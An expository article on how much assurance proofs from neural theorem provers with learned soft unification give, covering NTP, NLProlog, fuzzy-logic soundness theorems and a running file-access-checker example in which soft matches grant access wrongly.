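# How much assurance a formal proof gives when its matching steps are learned and soft

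## What does a proof guarantee, and how does a prover with learned matching work?

An automated prover is a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules that people have supplied. Databases use provers to answer questions that no single record answers, and security software uses them to decide who may do what. Their main attraction is that if the facts and rules are true, every conclusion they derive is guaranteed to be true, however long the derivation.

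A classical prover applies a rule to a fact only where the two use the same symbols. Since about 2017, researchers have built provers that relax this requirement. These provers compare symbols by a learned measure of similarity and accept a match when two different symbols score as close enough, so a rule about grandfathers also applies to a record about grandpas. This makes them much more flexible, but their output, which has the form of a proof and is usually called one, relies on a step that no classical prover would take. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on why it holds for classical proofs.

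### Facts, rules and backward chaining

A predicate is a symbol for a property or a relation. `public` might stand for a property of files, and `reads` for a relation between a computing job and a file. A predicate together with the things it applies to forms a statement called an atom. For example, `public(f3)` means that the file f3 is public. Constants, such as `f3` and `job7`, each name one particular thing. Variables, written as capital letters, can stand for anything. A fact is an atom without variables that the program treats as true.

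Consider a small checker that decides whether a job may read a file. Each job asks for a single file, and the checker has one rule:

`permitted(J) :- reads(J,F), public(F).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so under this rule a job J is permitted if it reads a file F and F is public. The part before `:-` is the head of the rule, and the part after it is the body. J and F are variables, so the rule applies to every job and every file. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) surveys systems that combine logic with learning. It calls a rule with exactly one conclusion a definite clause, and treats a fact as a definite clause with an empty body.

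Suppose the checker's records contain `reads(job7,f3)` and `public(f3)`, and an administrator asks whether `permitted(job7)` holds. The standard procedure, made famous by the programming language Prolog, is backward chaining, which starts from the goal and works back towards the facts. The prover searches its facts and rule heads for one that fits `permitted(job7)`, and finds that the head `permitted(J)` fits if J is job7. The body of the rule then supplies two new goals, `reads(job7,F)` and `public(F)`. The fact `reads(job7,f3)` fits the first if F is f3. F must have the same value in the second goal, which becomes `public(f3)` and is already among the facts. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

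*Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) describes this as a search with two kinds of branching. The facts and rules that might prove a goal form an "or", because only one of them has to succeed, while the conditions in a rule's body form an "and", because all of them must be proved.

The "fitting" in each step is unification. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) traces the idea to Herbrand in 1930 and Robinson in 1965. It describes an algorithm that goes through two expressions in parallel and collects the smallest set of variable bindings that makes them equal, or reports failure if no bindings can. In an example from Marra and colleagues, `p(a,Y)` and `p(X,b)` unify when X is bound to a and Y to b. But `p(a)` and `q(a)` do not unify, because p and q are different fixed symbols and binding variables cannot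 change them.

Failed unification keeps the search small. In his doctoral thesis, *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, Rocktäschel (2017) works through a family tree with five facts and two rules. Given a query for a grandparent and a grandchild, the prover applies the rule that grandfathers are grandparents, then the rule that the father of a parent is a grandfather, and then two facts about Abe, Homer and Lisa. It returns Abe and Lisa. In a companion example, he draws the full search tree and observes that most branches stop early because unification fails.

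The family tree also shows a drawback of exact matching. One of its five facts is `grandpaOf(ABE, LISA)`, but neither rule mentions `grandpaOf`, so the prover cannot use this fact. If it were the only fact connecting Abe and Lisa, the prover would find no grandparent for Lisa, although a human reader could name one.

### Why the conclusions are true

The guarantee is called soundness. If the premises, meaning the facts and the rules together, are true, then whatever the prover proves is also true.

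Stating this exactly requires a definition of truth that does not mention proofs, and Marra and colleagues give the usual one. An interpretation makes each atom either true or false, with no degrees in between. It is a model of a rule if the head is true whenever the whole body is true, and a model of a program if it is a model of every fact and rule in the program. Each program of definite clauses has a smallest model, called the least Herbrand model, which contains the facts that the program logically entails. For example, if a program contains the facts a and b and the rules "d if a and b" and "b if c", its smallest model is {a, b, d}. The atom c is absent because nothing in the program supports it.

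Any finished proof can be read from the facts up to the goal. The facts are assumed to be true. Each step applies a rule whose conditions the proof has already established, and concludes the rule's head. The rule is true for every choice of its variables, and its conditions are true for the choice made in that step, so the head is true for that choice too. The same reasoning applies to every step, so the goal is true however long the proof is.

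This reasoning requires the condition in the rule to be the same statement that the proof has already established. Exact unification ensures this, because the two expressions match symbol by symbol once the variables are bound. If the proof had established `shared(f3)` and the rule required `public(f3)`, the argument would stop, because nothing in the premises makes `public(f3)` follow from `shared(f3)`.

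A sound prover can still reach a false conclusion if it starts from a false record. And when its search finds no proof, the goal may still be true. These limits suit an access checker, which refuses whatever it cannot prove. Gaps in what it can prove cause needless refusals, but it can wrongly grant access only because of a false fact or a false rule, so an auditor knows to check those.

### The Neural Theorem Prover

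Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, kept backward chaining but removed the test for identity. Their system, the Neural Theorem Prover, was meant to fill in the many true facts missing from large collections, where different contributors use different words for the same relation. *CPUNeSy* (2026) places it among a series of systems from 2016 to 2022 that made the handling of predicates trainable. The system was not designed for safety, and it would be unfair to fault it for lacking a guarantee its inventors did not claim.

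The system gives each predicate and each constant a vector, that is, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Such vectors also go by the name embeddings. Where a classical prover would ask whether two symbols are identical, the Neural Theorem Prover measures the distance between their vectors and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity(a, b) = exp(−distance(a, b) / 2μ²)

Rocktäschel and Riedel set μ to 1/√2, so the denominator is 1 and the score is exp(−distance). Identical vectors score exactly 1. A distance of 0.05 gives a score of about 0.95, 0.22 gives about 0.80, and 3 gives about 0.05. The score never reaches zero, though at a distance of 10 it is below one in twenty thousand.

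A soft match, known in the literature as soft or weak unification, is a unification step that accepts two different symbols and attaches such a score. The prover binds variables exactly as Prolog would, and this leaves the score unchanged. But it compares constants, such as `job7` and `job6` or BART and LISA, by distance, just as it compares predicates.

While building a proof, the system keeps track of the variable bindings made so far and a running score, which starts at 1. Each time it compares two symbols, it sets the score to the minimum of the old score and the symbols' similarity. In Rocktäschel and Riedel's example, an earlier part of the proof has scored 0.7, so the finished proof cannot score higher, however good the remaining matches are. The final score, called the proof score, equals the similarity of the worst match in the proof.

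Rocktäschel explains in his thesis that the prover takes the minimum score because a proof succeeds only if all its unifications succeed, so the scores should combine the way "and" does. Multiplication would also have met that requirement, but he rejected it because he expected it to make training unstable over longer proofs. His choice did not depend on which rule better reflects the chance that the conclusion is true.

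A goal may have many proofs. The system scores all of them up to a fixed depth and reports the best. Putting the pieces together,

score of a goal = max over its proofs of (min over the matches in the proof of exp(−distance))

A follow-up on speed, *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* (2018), restates the same scheme, in which the highest-scoring proof supplies the answer.

A classical match fails whenever two fixed symbols differ, which they nearly always do. In this system, Rocktäschel and Riedel note, a match fails outright only if the two atoms have different numbers of arguments. The system also cuts off any proof that would apply the same rule twice, because it could loop, and it stops at the depth limit. Everything else succeeds with a positive score, so almost any goal has a proof if the collection contains a fact with the right number of arguments.

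Marra and colleagues give the example of a program that contains the fact `mother(an,bob)`, meaning that An is Bob's mother. The Neural Theorem Prover can prove that Bob is An's child in two ways. One uses a rule that swaps the two arguments, which is sensible. The other matches the goal `child(bob,an)` directly against the fact `mother(an,bob)`, and so treats "child" as similar to "mother", Bob as similar to An, and An as similar to Bob. This second match also counts as a proof, though ideally one with a low score.

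The number of extra proofs grows quickly. For a rule with two conditions and a collection of 1,000 facts, Rocktäschel and Riedel count 1,000,000 proof scores, since each of the thousand ways to match the first condition can be combined with a thousand ways to match the second. They therefore keep only the few best partial proofs after the first condition, which usually preserves the best proof. A classical prover's result is simply that a proof exists, but for this prover that fact is almost uninformative without the score.

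### Where the scores come from

The vectors start out random, so the first similarity scores are meaningless. Training then pushes the proof scores of known facts towards 1. The system hides each fact while training on it, because otherwise it could prove the fact by matching it with itself and learn nothing.

A system trained only to raise scores would end up accepting everything, so training also needs examples of false statements. Large collections of facts rarely contain any, so Rocktäschel and Riedel create them by corrupting known facts. They replace one or both of a fact's arguments with randomly drawn constants, check that the result is not in the collection, and push its score towards 0. For example, `reads(job2,f1)` might become `reads(job2,f9)`. This check does not distinguish a false statement from a true one that nobody recorded, so job2 might in fact read f9 every night. Corruption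 also leaves the predicate unchanged, so no training example is a true statement with its predicate swapped for a near neighbour.

*Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration* (2019) points out that a single training step changes only two vectors, the pair in the worst match of the best proof, because the prover takes the minimum score within each proof and the maximum across proofs. Partly for speed, Rocktäschel and Riedel trained a second version of the prover jointly with ComplEx, which scores single facts from the same vectors without constructing proofs. That version's similarity scores therefore depend partly on a model that does no multi-step reasoning.

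The prover can also learn rules. The user supplies a template, such as "relation 1 holds between X and Y if relation 2 holds between X and Z and relation 3 holds between Z and Y", and training finds vectors for the unknown relations. From a collection of facts about countries, the prover learned, with a confidence of 0.63, the rule that a country lies in a region if a neighbouring country lies there. Rocktäschel and Riedel remark that neighbours may lie in different regions, so the rule "will not always hold". When a proof uses such a rule, one of its explicit premises is a guess, which adds to any uncertainty from the matching.

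Rocktäschel and Riedel report that the system beat ComplEx on three of four collections. Three of the collections used a ranking test, which took a true fact the system had not seen, generated every corrupted version of it, and ranked them all by score. This is a sensible test for filling gaps, but it measures only whether true facts score above their rivals. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged, so the test gives no reason to think that a score of 0.80 marks a conclusion anyone should act on.

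### NLProlog

Two years later, *NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to ordinary text. The task was to answer questions by combining statements from several documents. If one document states that Socrates was born in Athens and another that Athens is in Greece, the system should answer "Greece" when asked for his country of birth.

NLProlog largely avoids translating sentences into logical notation, which is error-prone. It finds the names in a sentence, replaces two of them with placeholders, and uses the result as the predicate. For example, "Socrates was born in Athens and his father was Sophronicus" becomes a relation between Socrates and Athens with the predicate "ENT1 was born in ENT2 and his father was Sophronicus". Two documents hardly ever contain the same predicate, so exact unification would be nearly useless. NLProlog instead compares predicates as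 vectors, which it gets from a sentence encoder, a network trained beforehand to turn sentences into vectors.

The similarity score also differs. NLProlog takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

similarity(a, b) = ½ (1 + cosine(a, b))

On this scale, vectors at right angles score 0.5, and a score of 0.80 corresponds to a cosine of 0.6, or an angle of about 53 degrees. In the Neural Theorem Prover, a score of 0.80 corresponds to a distance of 0.22. The two scales cover the same interval, but their scores aren't comparable.

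Weber and colleagues combine the matches within a proof by taking either their minimum or their product. Across proofs they take the maximum, as before. They also introduce a threshold, a score below which the prover does not match two symbols. They set it to 0.5 and limit proofs to three levels. Whenever the search finds a complete proof, the threshold rises to that proof's score. Adding steps can never increase a minimum or a product of such scores, so this pruning discards no better proof. With the threshold, a goal can once more lack a proof, but the threshold's purpose in NLProlog is to keep the search manageable. Weber and colleagues do not argue that a match above 0.5 is correct, and they describe the resulting proof score both as a "truth degree" and as a probability.

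Much of NLProlog's success comes from matching entities rather than relations. In one published proof, it correctly concludes that the Oktabrskiy Big Concert Hall is in Russia by matching the hall with Saint Petersburg. A concert hall is not a city, but the match gives the right answer because both are in the same country. Weber and colleagues tested how much depends on such matches. On questions about drug interactions, accuracy on the development data was 65.8% with the full system, 64.3% without any rule templates, and 37.1% without the trained layer that adjusts the entity vectors. They conclude that much of the reasoning happens in the vectors. Accuracy on the hidden test set for the same task was only 29.3%, for reasons they could not diagnose. About half of the wrong answers they examined on other questions came from matching the wrong entities.

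### The checker with soft matches

Return to the access checker, now with more realistic records. The system that logs file access uses the word "opens", and the system that stores files uses the word "shared". The checker still has its one rule, but its facts are these:

`opens(job7,f3)`

`shared(f3)`

A classical prover given the goal `permitted(job7)` reduces it to `reads(job7,F)` and `public(F)`. It finds no fact with the predicate `reads`, so it stops and the job gets no access.

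Suppose a prover with learned matching has the same rule and facts, and training has produced a similarity of 0.95 between `reads` and `opens` and of 0.80 between `public` and `shared`. The goal matches the head of the rule exactly. The condition `reads(job7,F)` matches `opens(job7,f3)` with similarity 0.95, which binds F to f3. The condition `public(f3)` then matches `shared(f3)` with similarity 0.80. Both conditions are met, so the prover returns a complete proof.

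Its score depends on the rule for combining 0.95 and 0.80. Such rules are called t-norms in fuzzy logic, the branch of logic in which statements can be true to a degree. Marra and colleagues list three standard ones.

| t-norm | Value of "a and b" | Proof score for 0.95 and 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | min(a, b) | 0.80 |
| Product | a × b | 0.76 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.75 |

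The minimum keeps the weaker match's score and ignores the other. The product multiplies the two scores, so each imperfect match lowers the result. The Łukasiewicz rule adds up the shortfalls from 1, here 0.05 and 0.20, and subtracts the total from 1. All three agree with ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1, so a proof with no soft matches scores 1 under each. The Neural Theorem Prover uses the minimum, and NLProlog uses the minimum or the product. The Łukasiewicz rule is used in fuzzy systems such as Probabilistic Soft Logic, which applies it to weighted rules.

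To act on the score, the checker needs a threshold for whole proofs. With any threshold up to 0.75, it accepts this proof under all three rules and allows job7 to read f3.

The owner of f3 shared it with only one team, and job7 belongs to a different team, so the conclusion `permitted(job7)` is false. It is false even though both records and the rule are correct and the prover followed its design at every step.

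It helps to write down what the two soft matches added. Each of them did the work of a rule that nobody had stated:

`reads(J,F) :- opens(J,F).`

`public(F) :- shared(F).`

These are the matching assumptions. If both were added as premises, a classical prover would derive `permitted(job7)` from the two records without any soft matching, and the soundness argument would apply in full. Since the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. The records and the original rule are correct, and job7 does read what it opens, so the false premise is the assumption that every shared file is public, which fails for f3. A false match is a soft match that the prover accepts even though its matching assumption is false in the case at hand.

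Seen this way, the prover's inferences were valid, but it had added a premise that it was not given, and its output showed a number in place of that premise. An administrator who reads "public/shared, 0.80" learns that two vectors lie close together, but would probably have objected if the output had included the premise "every shared file is public."

The score is also needed to rule out mismatched symbols, which unification used to do alone. Suppose the file record read `encrypted(f3)` in place of `shared(f3)`. The Neural Theorem Prover would still match it with `public(f3)`, since both have one argument, and would still return a proof of `permitted(job7)`, with only the score changed. It would also find a second proof that skips the rule and matches the goal `permitted(job7)` directly with `encrypted(f3)`, treating `job7` as similar to `f3`.

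### Soft search and soft checking

Neural networks can be used in theorem proving without compromising soundness if an exact checker verifies every step, because soundness depends only on the steps the checker accepts. A network can propose which rule to try next or write an entire proof. If the proof is wrong, the checker rejects it and only time is wasted.

Other designs use the learned part before the prover. *SoftReason* (AbdAlmageed, 2026) describes two of them, LINC and Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a question into logical formulas and an exact prover or solver then derives the conclusion. If the translation is wrong, the prover starts from false premises, but anyone can inspect those premises, and the steps from them to the conclusion are exact. *CPUNeSy* likewise keeps a separate symbolic state and checks each update to it before execution.

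The difficulty arises when a similarity score decides whether a step is accepted and no exact test follows. In SoftReason, which answers questions about images, everything is soft except the choice of the final answer. It stores a number between 0 and 1 for every combination of a predicate and two entities, and its learned rules use weighted mixtures of all the predicates. AbdAlmageed shows that these rules reduce to ordinary ones if the weights collapse onto single predicates. Otherwise, there is no step at which one could check whether two symbols are the same.

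A soft check can also appear where a reader would expect an exact one. In *AGEL-Comp*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) built a video-game agent in which a language model proposes plans and a Neural Theorem Prover verifies them against rules that the agent has learned from experience. They describe the prover as a "formal verifier" that provides "a provable guarantee of a plan's validity" relative to those rules. But the prover compares symbols by the similarity of their vectors, so the soundness argument does not cover it. Averaged over four language models, the agent solved 60% of quests at the first attempt with the prover and 22.5% without it. These results are evidence that the prover is useful, but they do not guarantee that the plans it accepts are valid.

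The paper's illustration shows the gap, apparently by accident. The agent has learned the fact `is_harmful(fire)` and the rule `causes_damage(X) :- is_harmful(X)`. When it considers walking up to the fire, the verifier is supposed to prove `causes_damage(agent)` from these two. A classical prover could not do this, because it would bind X to the agent and then look for `is_harmful(agent)`, but the only available fact is about fire. The proof succeeds if the verifier matches the agent with the fire. The resulting warning is correct in the game, since fire does hurt the agent, but the premises do not imply it.

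## What does soundness mean when matches come in degrees?

In classical logic, a proof system is sound if true premises always lead to true conclusions. A soft proof ends in a number, so the obvious way to extend this definition is to let truth come in degrees and ask whether the number is right. Logicians proved soundness theorems of this kind well before anyone learned similarity scores from data. These theorems guarantee less than the word "soundness" suggests, and the Neural Theorem Prover does not meet their conditions.

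### A soundness theorem

The same hotel may appear as "Salas" in one database and as "Szalas" in another. Vojtas (2000), in *Declarative and Procedural Semantics of Fuzzy Similarity Based Unification*, asks when a fact about one name can answer a query about the other. He argues that a system cannot connect the two names without extra information, and he supplies it in two parts. Each pair of names gets a similarity score, and a set of axioms fixes what the prover may do with the scores. The most important axiom is this:

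if p holds of x, and x is similar to y, then p holds of y.

The "and" in this axiom is multiplication, so if p is fully true of x, and x and y have a similarity of 0.8, then p must be true of y to a degree of at least 0.8. Further axioms make similarity reflexive, symmetric and transitive.

An interpretation now gives every variable-free atom a number from 0 to 1, where a classical interpretation would make it true or false. The program attaches a number to each of its facts and rules. An interpretation is a model if it makes each of them at least as true as its number requires. The soundness theorem is then:

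If the prover computes degree x for a goal, the goal is true to at least degree x in every model of the program and the axioms.

The proof is by induction on the length of the computation. *Fuzzy Linguistic Logic Programming and its Applications* (2009) sets it out for a related language. If the computation only looks up a fact, the claim holds by the definition of a model. For a longer computation, suppose the claim holds for all shorter ones. Each condition in the rule's body is then at least as true as the prover computed. The functions that combine the conditions never decrease when their inputs increase, so the whole body is also at least as true as computed.

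The last step goes from the body to the head. Vojtas uses a graded version of the classical inference from "B" and "A if B" to "A". If B has degree x and "A if B" has degree y, the prover computes a degree for A from x and y. This is safe as long as the computed degree never exceeds the true one. Under multiplication, for example, if B has degree 0.8 and A has degree 0.6, then "A if B" has degree 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The prover multiplies 0.8 by 0.75 and gets 0.6, the true degree of A.

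The converse is called completeness. If a goal is true to at least degree x in every model, the prover can compute a degree as close to x as one likes.

The theorem covers the access checker after a small change of notation. Vojtas compares only the names of things, not predicates, but writing `shared(f3)` as `has(f3,shared)` turns the predicate into a name. The prover multiplies 0.95 by 0.80, and the theorem guarantees that `permitted(job7)` is true to a degree of at least 0.76 in every model.

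Yet job7 has no permission to read f3. The theorem still holds, because it covers only models of the axioms, and the actual situation is not one. The file f3 is shared, so `has(f3,shared)` has degree 1. The words "shared" and "public" have a similarity of 0.80, so the axiom requires `has(f3,public)` to have a degree of at least 0.80. But the owner shared the file with a single team, so the actual degree is 0 and the axiom fails.

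The theorem therefore certifies only the prover's arithmetic. It is also unclear what an administrator should make of "true to a degree of at least 0.76", since a job either has permission or does not. Vojtas acknowledges that a truth value of 0.8 "does not mean anything fixed in the real world" and is useful only in comparison with other truth values.

### The similarity relation is an input

Most later work builds on Maria Sessa's 2002 paper on approximate reasoning by similarity. In her version, as restated in *Lattice Operations on Terms over Similar Signatures* (Aït-Kaci and Pasi, 2017), the similarity of two expressions is the lowest similarity between any pair of corresponding symbols, and the match fails if the expressions have different numbers of arguments. The Neural Theorem Prover later combined essentially this scheme with learned vectors.

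Julián-Iranzo and Rubio-Manzano (2017), in *A sound and complete semantics for a similarity-based logic programming language*, proved soundness and completeness for a subset of Bousi~Prolog, an extension of Prolog in which the programmer writes the similarity scores into the program. A talk by Julián-Iranzo (2024), *Fuzzy Logic Programming based on Weak Unification*, gives a typical example. John has a degree in physics and likes teaching it, and the same is true of Mary and chemistry. In ordinary Prolog, a query for who can teach maths returns nobody. If the programmer adds that physics resembles maths to degree 0.8 and chemistry does to degree 0.6, Bousi~Prolog returns John with 0.8 and Mary with 0.6.

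The soundness theorem guarantees that the degree of 0.6 follows from what the programmer wrote, including their judgement that chemistry partly matches maths. It does not establish whether Mary is fit to teach maths.

Recent theorems depend on the similarity relation in the same way. *Higher-Order Pattern Unification Modulo Similarity Relations* (Dundua and Kutsia, 2025) extends soft matching to expressions whose variables can stand for functions. Its algorithm takes two expressions, a similarity relation and a threshold. The paper proves that if the algorithm returns variable bindings and a degree, the degree is at least the threshold and equals the similarity of the two expressions under those bindings. In the paper's example, the symbols f and g have a similarity of 0.8, and a and b have a similarity of 0.6. The algorithm finds a match of degree 0.6 when the threshold is 0.4 and correctly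 reports failure when the threshold is 0.7.

This is stronger than a lower bound because the degree is exact, but it is exact only relative to the relation the user supplied. With a different relation, the algorithm would return a different degree, and the proof would guarantee that one just as well.

It therefore matters a great deal where the similarity relation comes from, and practice is starting to change. *Similarity-based OSF Logic for Flexible SPARQL Query Answering* (Milanese and Pasi, 2026) describes software that relaxes database queries that would otherwise return nothing. In its example, every professor is a lecturer and the user has declared lecturers similar to teachers to degree 0.5, so the software concludes that professors are teachers to degree 0.5. It can then answer a query for people who teach and do research at the same institution, a query it would otherwise reject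 as contradictory. Users currently declare these similarities by hand, but Milanese and Pasi plan to add automatic estimates from vector embeddings.

When a prover learns its match scores instead of using scores set by people, its reasoning rules are just as correct as before, but nobody has looked at a score such as 0.5 for matching "lecturer" with "teacher" and decided that it is reasonable. A soundness theorem cannot show that the scores are reasonable, because they enter the theorem as premises.

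### Provability in degrees

Fuzzy logic has a more general account of what a graded proof establishes. In work published in 1979, Jan Pavelka defined two numbers for each formula. Its truth degree is the lowest value it takes in any model of the premises, and its provability degree is the upper limit of the degrees that proofs can establish for it. Pavelka showed that the two numbers are equal in Łukasiewicz logic. Petr Hájek later simplified the system, and Vojtas works within Hájek's framework. A series of proofs may approach a degree that no single proof reaches, and the phrase "as close as one likes" in the completeness theorem reflects this.

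In *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics*, Fagin, Riegel and Gray (2020) wanted something more exact than lower bounds. They point out that the usual complete axiom systems, including Hájek's, derive only formulas whose value is 1. In their logic, a sentence pairs several formulas with the set of value combinations they may take.

Giving each statement a separate range of values loses information about which combinations of values are possible. Suppose "A or B" has the value 0.5, and "or" takes the maximum. Then A and B each lie between 0 and 0.5. Those ranges allow both to be 0.3, but at least one must be exactly 0.5.

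Their system has one axiom, that every formula has a value between 0 and 1, and a few rules. The key rule discards every combination of values that the connectives do not allow. Fagin and colleagues prove the system sound and complete for all the common real-valued logics, and they give a decision procedure based on linear programming for the minimum and Łukasiewicz logics. *New foundations of reasoning via real-valued first-order logics* (Badia, Fagin and Noguera, 2022) extends the approach to first-order logic, which has variables and quantifiers.

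The method gives precise answers when applied to the checker. In Łukasiewicz logic, for example, "if A then B" has the value min(1, 1 − A + B). Suppose that "if f3 is shared, then f3 is public" has the value 0.8, and that "f3 is shared" has a value between 0.9 and 1. Then the value of "f3 is public" is exactly 0.2 below that of "f3 is shared", so it lies between 0.7 and 0.8, which is the tightest range the premises allow. But if the checker computed the 0.8 from two vectors, the precision of this range is no assurance that it is correct.

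### Writing the matching assumptions out

Sessa's work also shows what a soft proof does establish. *Similarity-based Reasoning in Qualified Logic Programming* (Caballero, Rodríguez-Artalejo and Romero-Díaz, 2010) reports that she proved a correspondence between soft resolution on a program and classical resolution on a transformed program. One of the transformations, described in *A multi context-based Approximate Reasoning* (Blandi and Sessa, 2004), only adds clauses. For a chosen level between 0 and 1, it adds every clause whose similarity to an existing clause is at least that level. An atom's degree is then the highest level at which it follows from the extended program by ordinary logic.

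For the checker, a level of 0.95 adds `reads(job7,f3)` and a version of the rule that uses `opens`, but not `public(f3)`, so `permitted(job7)` does not follow. Lowering the level to 0.80 also adds `public(f3)`, and the conclusion follows. The degree is therefore 0.80, the same as the minimum rule gives. On this reading, the degree is the highest level for admitting new premises at which the conclusion can be derived.

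One can keep the same accounts with matching assumptions, which are easier to read. The whole proof for job7 then looks like this:

| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `permitted(J) :- reads(J,F), public(F).` | given |
| 2 | `opens(job7,f3)` | given |
| 3 | `shared(f3)` | given |
| 4 | `reads(J,F) :- opens(J,F).` | assumed, score 0.95 |
| 5 | `public(F) :- shared(F).` | assumed, score 0.80 |
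| 6 | `reads(job7,f3)` | from 2 and 4 |
| 7 | `public(f3)` | from 3 and 5 |
| 8 | `permitted(job7)` | from 1, 6 and 7 |

Every step is exact, so line 8 is true if lines 1 to 5 are. The soft proof showed only three of those five premises.

Working systems already do something close to this. Bousi~Prolog compiles similarity scores into extra clauses. If p resembles q to degree 0.9 and the program contains `p(a)`, the compiler produces a clause for q with 0.9 attached, as Julián-Iranzo shows. Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, do the same for learned scores. They translate each program of their system, DeepSoftLog, into one where every possible soft match is an explicit fact with a score, such as "landslide matches earthquake, 0.5". They prove that soft matching on the original program gives the same results as ordinary unification on the translation.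 Fontana and Formato (2002), in *A similarity-based resolution rule*, had already described the degree of a match as the penalty for treating two terms as equal.

The validity of the rewritten proof should give little comfort, because one can rewrite any soft proof this way, even a silly one. If f3's record read `encrypted(f3)`, line 5 would become "every encrypted file is public", and the proof would be just as valid. Rewriting lists what a person would have to believe to accept the conclusion, but adds no evidence for it.

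The list can also be broader than a single proof needs. Line 8 only requires line 5 to hold for f3. But the score of 0.80 applies to a pair of words, so the prover would make the same assumption about every shared file in the system. An administrator who confirms that f3 is public has checked this proof but learned very little about proofs involving other files.

### A score of 1

A proof with a score of 1 is free of matching assumptions only if no two different symbols ever score 1 with each other. Blandi and Sessa call a similarity relation with this property strict. Under each of the three t-norms, a proof scores 1 only if all its matches do, so with a strict relation every match is between identical symbols. Dundua and Kutsia state that with a threshold of 1 their algorithm computes ordinary unifiers. This also holds only if the relation is strict, but the definition they use requires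 only that every symbol score 1 with itself and allows it to score 1 with another.

Some programs use relations that are not strict. One of Julián-Iranzo's sets the similarity of b and c to 1 so that a search for "ab" also finds "ac". This is a sensible use, but a proof that relies on it gets a perfect score even though it assumes that b matches c.

Learned vectors can give two different symbols a perfect match score without anyone choosing it. Maene and De Raedt note that two different symbols may lie at distance zero. NLProlog's cosine gives a score of 1 to any two vectors that point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Rounding adds slightly to the problem, because the common 32-bit format evaluates exp(−distance) as exactly 1 for vectors a billionth apart. To recover classical soundness, a checker would need a threshold of 1 and a separate test that the symbols are identical,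 which amounts to ordinary unification.

### Equivalent programs with different scores

In the approaches discussed so far, each goal has a definite degree once the similarity relation is given. This is not true of the Neural Theorem Prover. In classical logic, rewording a program without changing its meaning never changes what follows from it. Maene and De Raedt therefore call a score well-defined if logically equivalent programs always give it the same value. They show with a small example that the Neural Theorem Prover's score is not well-defined.

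Their first program has a rule that anything with the property p is equal to itself, along with three things that have the property:

`eq(X,X) :- p(X).`

`p(a). p(b). p(c).`

Their second program keeps the three facts about p but replaces the rule with its three instances, `eq(a,a)`, `eq(b,b)` and `eq(c,c)`.

Both programs imply exactly the same atoms. If a and b have a similarity of 0.5, and c has a similarity of 0.7 with each of them, neither program implies `eq(a,b)`.

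With the first program, the prover matches `eq(a,b)` against `eq(X,X)`. It binds X to a, then has to match b with a, which scores 0.5. The condition `p(a)` is a fact and scores 1. The proof score is the minimum, 0.5. Binding X to b gives the same result.

With the second program, the prover can match the goal against any of the three facts. `eq(a,a)` and `eq(b,b)` each require matching a with b, so those proofs score 0.5. `eq(c,c)` requires matching a with c and b with c. Both matches score 0.7, so the minimum is also 0.7. The prover reports the best proof, so the goal scores 0.7.

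With a threshold of 0.6, the prover therefore rejects the goal under the first program and accepts it under the second. This happens because the repeated variable X must stand for one thing throughout, and the prover only tries a and b, which appear in the query. It never tries c. The second program explicitly includes the case where X is c, and c resembles both a and b.

This could matter for access control. Suppose a policy lets each team's jobs read that team's own files. One administrator writes it as a rule with a repeated variable, `may_read(T,T) :- team(T)`, and another writes it as a table with one line per team. Both are reasonable, and they mean the same thing. Now suppose the red and blue teams have a similarity of 0.5, and the green team has a similarity of 0.7 with each. With a threshold of 0.6, the rule keeps red jobs out of blue files, but the table lets them in because red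 and blue both match the green team's line.

Julián-Iranzo describes a related failure in Bousi~Prolog. The program consists of the single statement `p(X,X)`, with a similarity of 0.8 between a and b and 0.75 between b and c. With Sessa's matching algorithm, the prover can prove `p(b,b)` but not `p(c,a)`. Adding `p(b,b)` to the program as a fact makes `p(c,a)` provable with degree 0.75. Adding something already proved should never change what can be proved, but here a prover that stored its intermediate results to save time would prove more than a prover that did not.

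Both examples depend on scores that are not transitive under the minimum. If c has a similarity of 0.7 with both a and b, minimum-transitivity requires a and b to score at least 0.7 with each other, but here they score 0.5. Sessa's theorems assume transitivity, and *A Transformation-based Implementation for CLP with Qualification and Proximity* (2012) notes that matching algorithms designed for transitive relations miss some answers without it. Bousi~Prolog leaves transitivity off by default, and it now offers both Sessa's algorithm and one that makes each symbol keep the same role throughout a computation. But Donnermair (2024), in *Semantics for proximity-based logic programming*, lists the 2023 account of that language as having no declarative semantics, that is, no definition of truth against which to prove the new algorithm sound.

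The Neural Theorem Prover's scores are transitive under multiplication. The score of a and b is always at least the product of the other two, because the prover computes scores as exp(−distance) and the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. In the example that product is 0.49, just below 0.5. The problem arises because the prover takes the minimum of the scores; if it multiplied them, both programs would give 0.5.

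Multiplying the scores of all matches, however, counts a match twice if the prover uses it twice. Writing the condition `public(F)` twice in the checker's rule changes nothing logically, but it lowers the score for job7 from 0.76 to 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.61, so job7 no longer passes a threshold of 0.7. Dundua and Kutsia give a similar case, in which a substitution repeats an argument and reduces the similarity of two expressions from 0.5 to 0.25. Taking the minimum avoids this problem, because repeating a score does not change the minimum.

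Maene and De Raedt add that minimum-transitivity would remove their example, but the underlying problem would remain in programs that use negation. Of the five systems they compare, Bousi~Prolog and their own DeepSoftLog have well-defined scores, and the Neural Theorem Prover and two others do not. DeepSoftLog's scores are well-defined because it treats each soft match as an uncertain fact with a probability, and counts that probability once however often a proof uses the match.

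## Can a proof score be read as the probability that the conclusion is true?

With the product rule, the access checker gives `permitted(job7)` a score of 0.76. This means a 76% chance that job7 is entitled to read the file only if 0.95 and 0.80 are the probabilities of particular events and multiplying them suits the way those events are related. DeepSoftLog, the most careful attempt so far, combines its numbers correctly as long as the matches are independent. But its similarity scores come from distances between vectors, and nothing in its design makes them probabilities.

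### Degrees of truth are not probabilities

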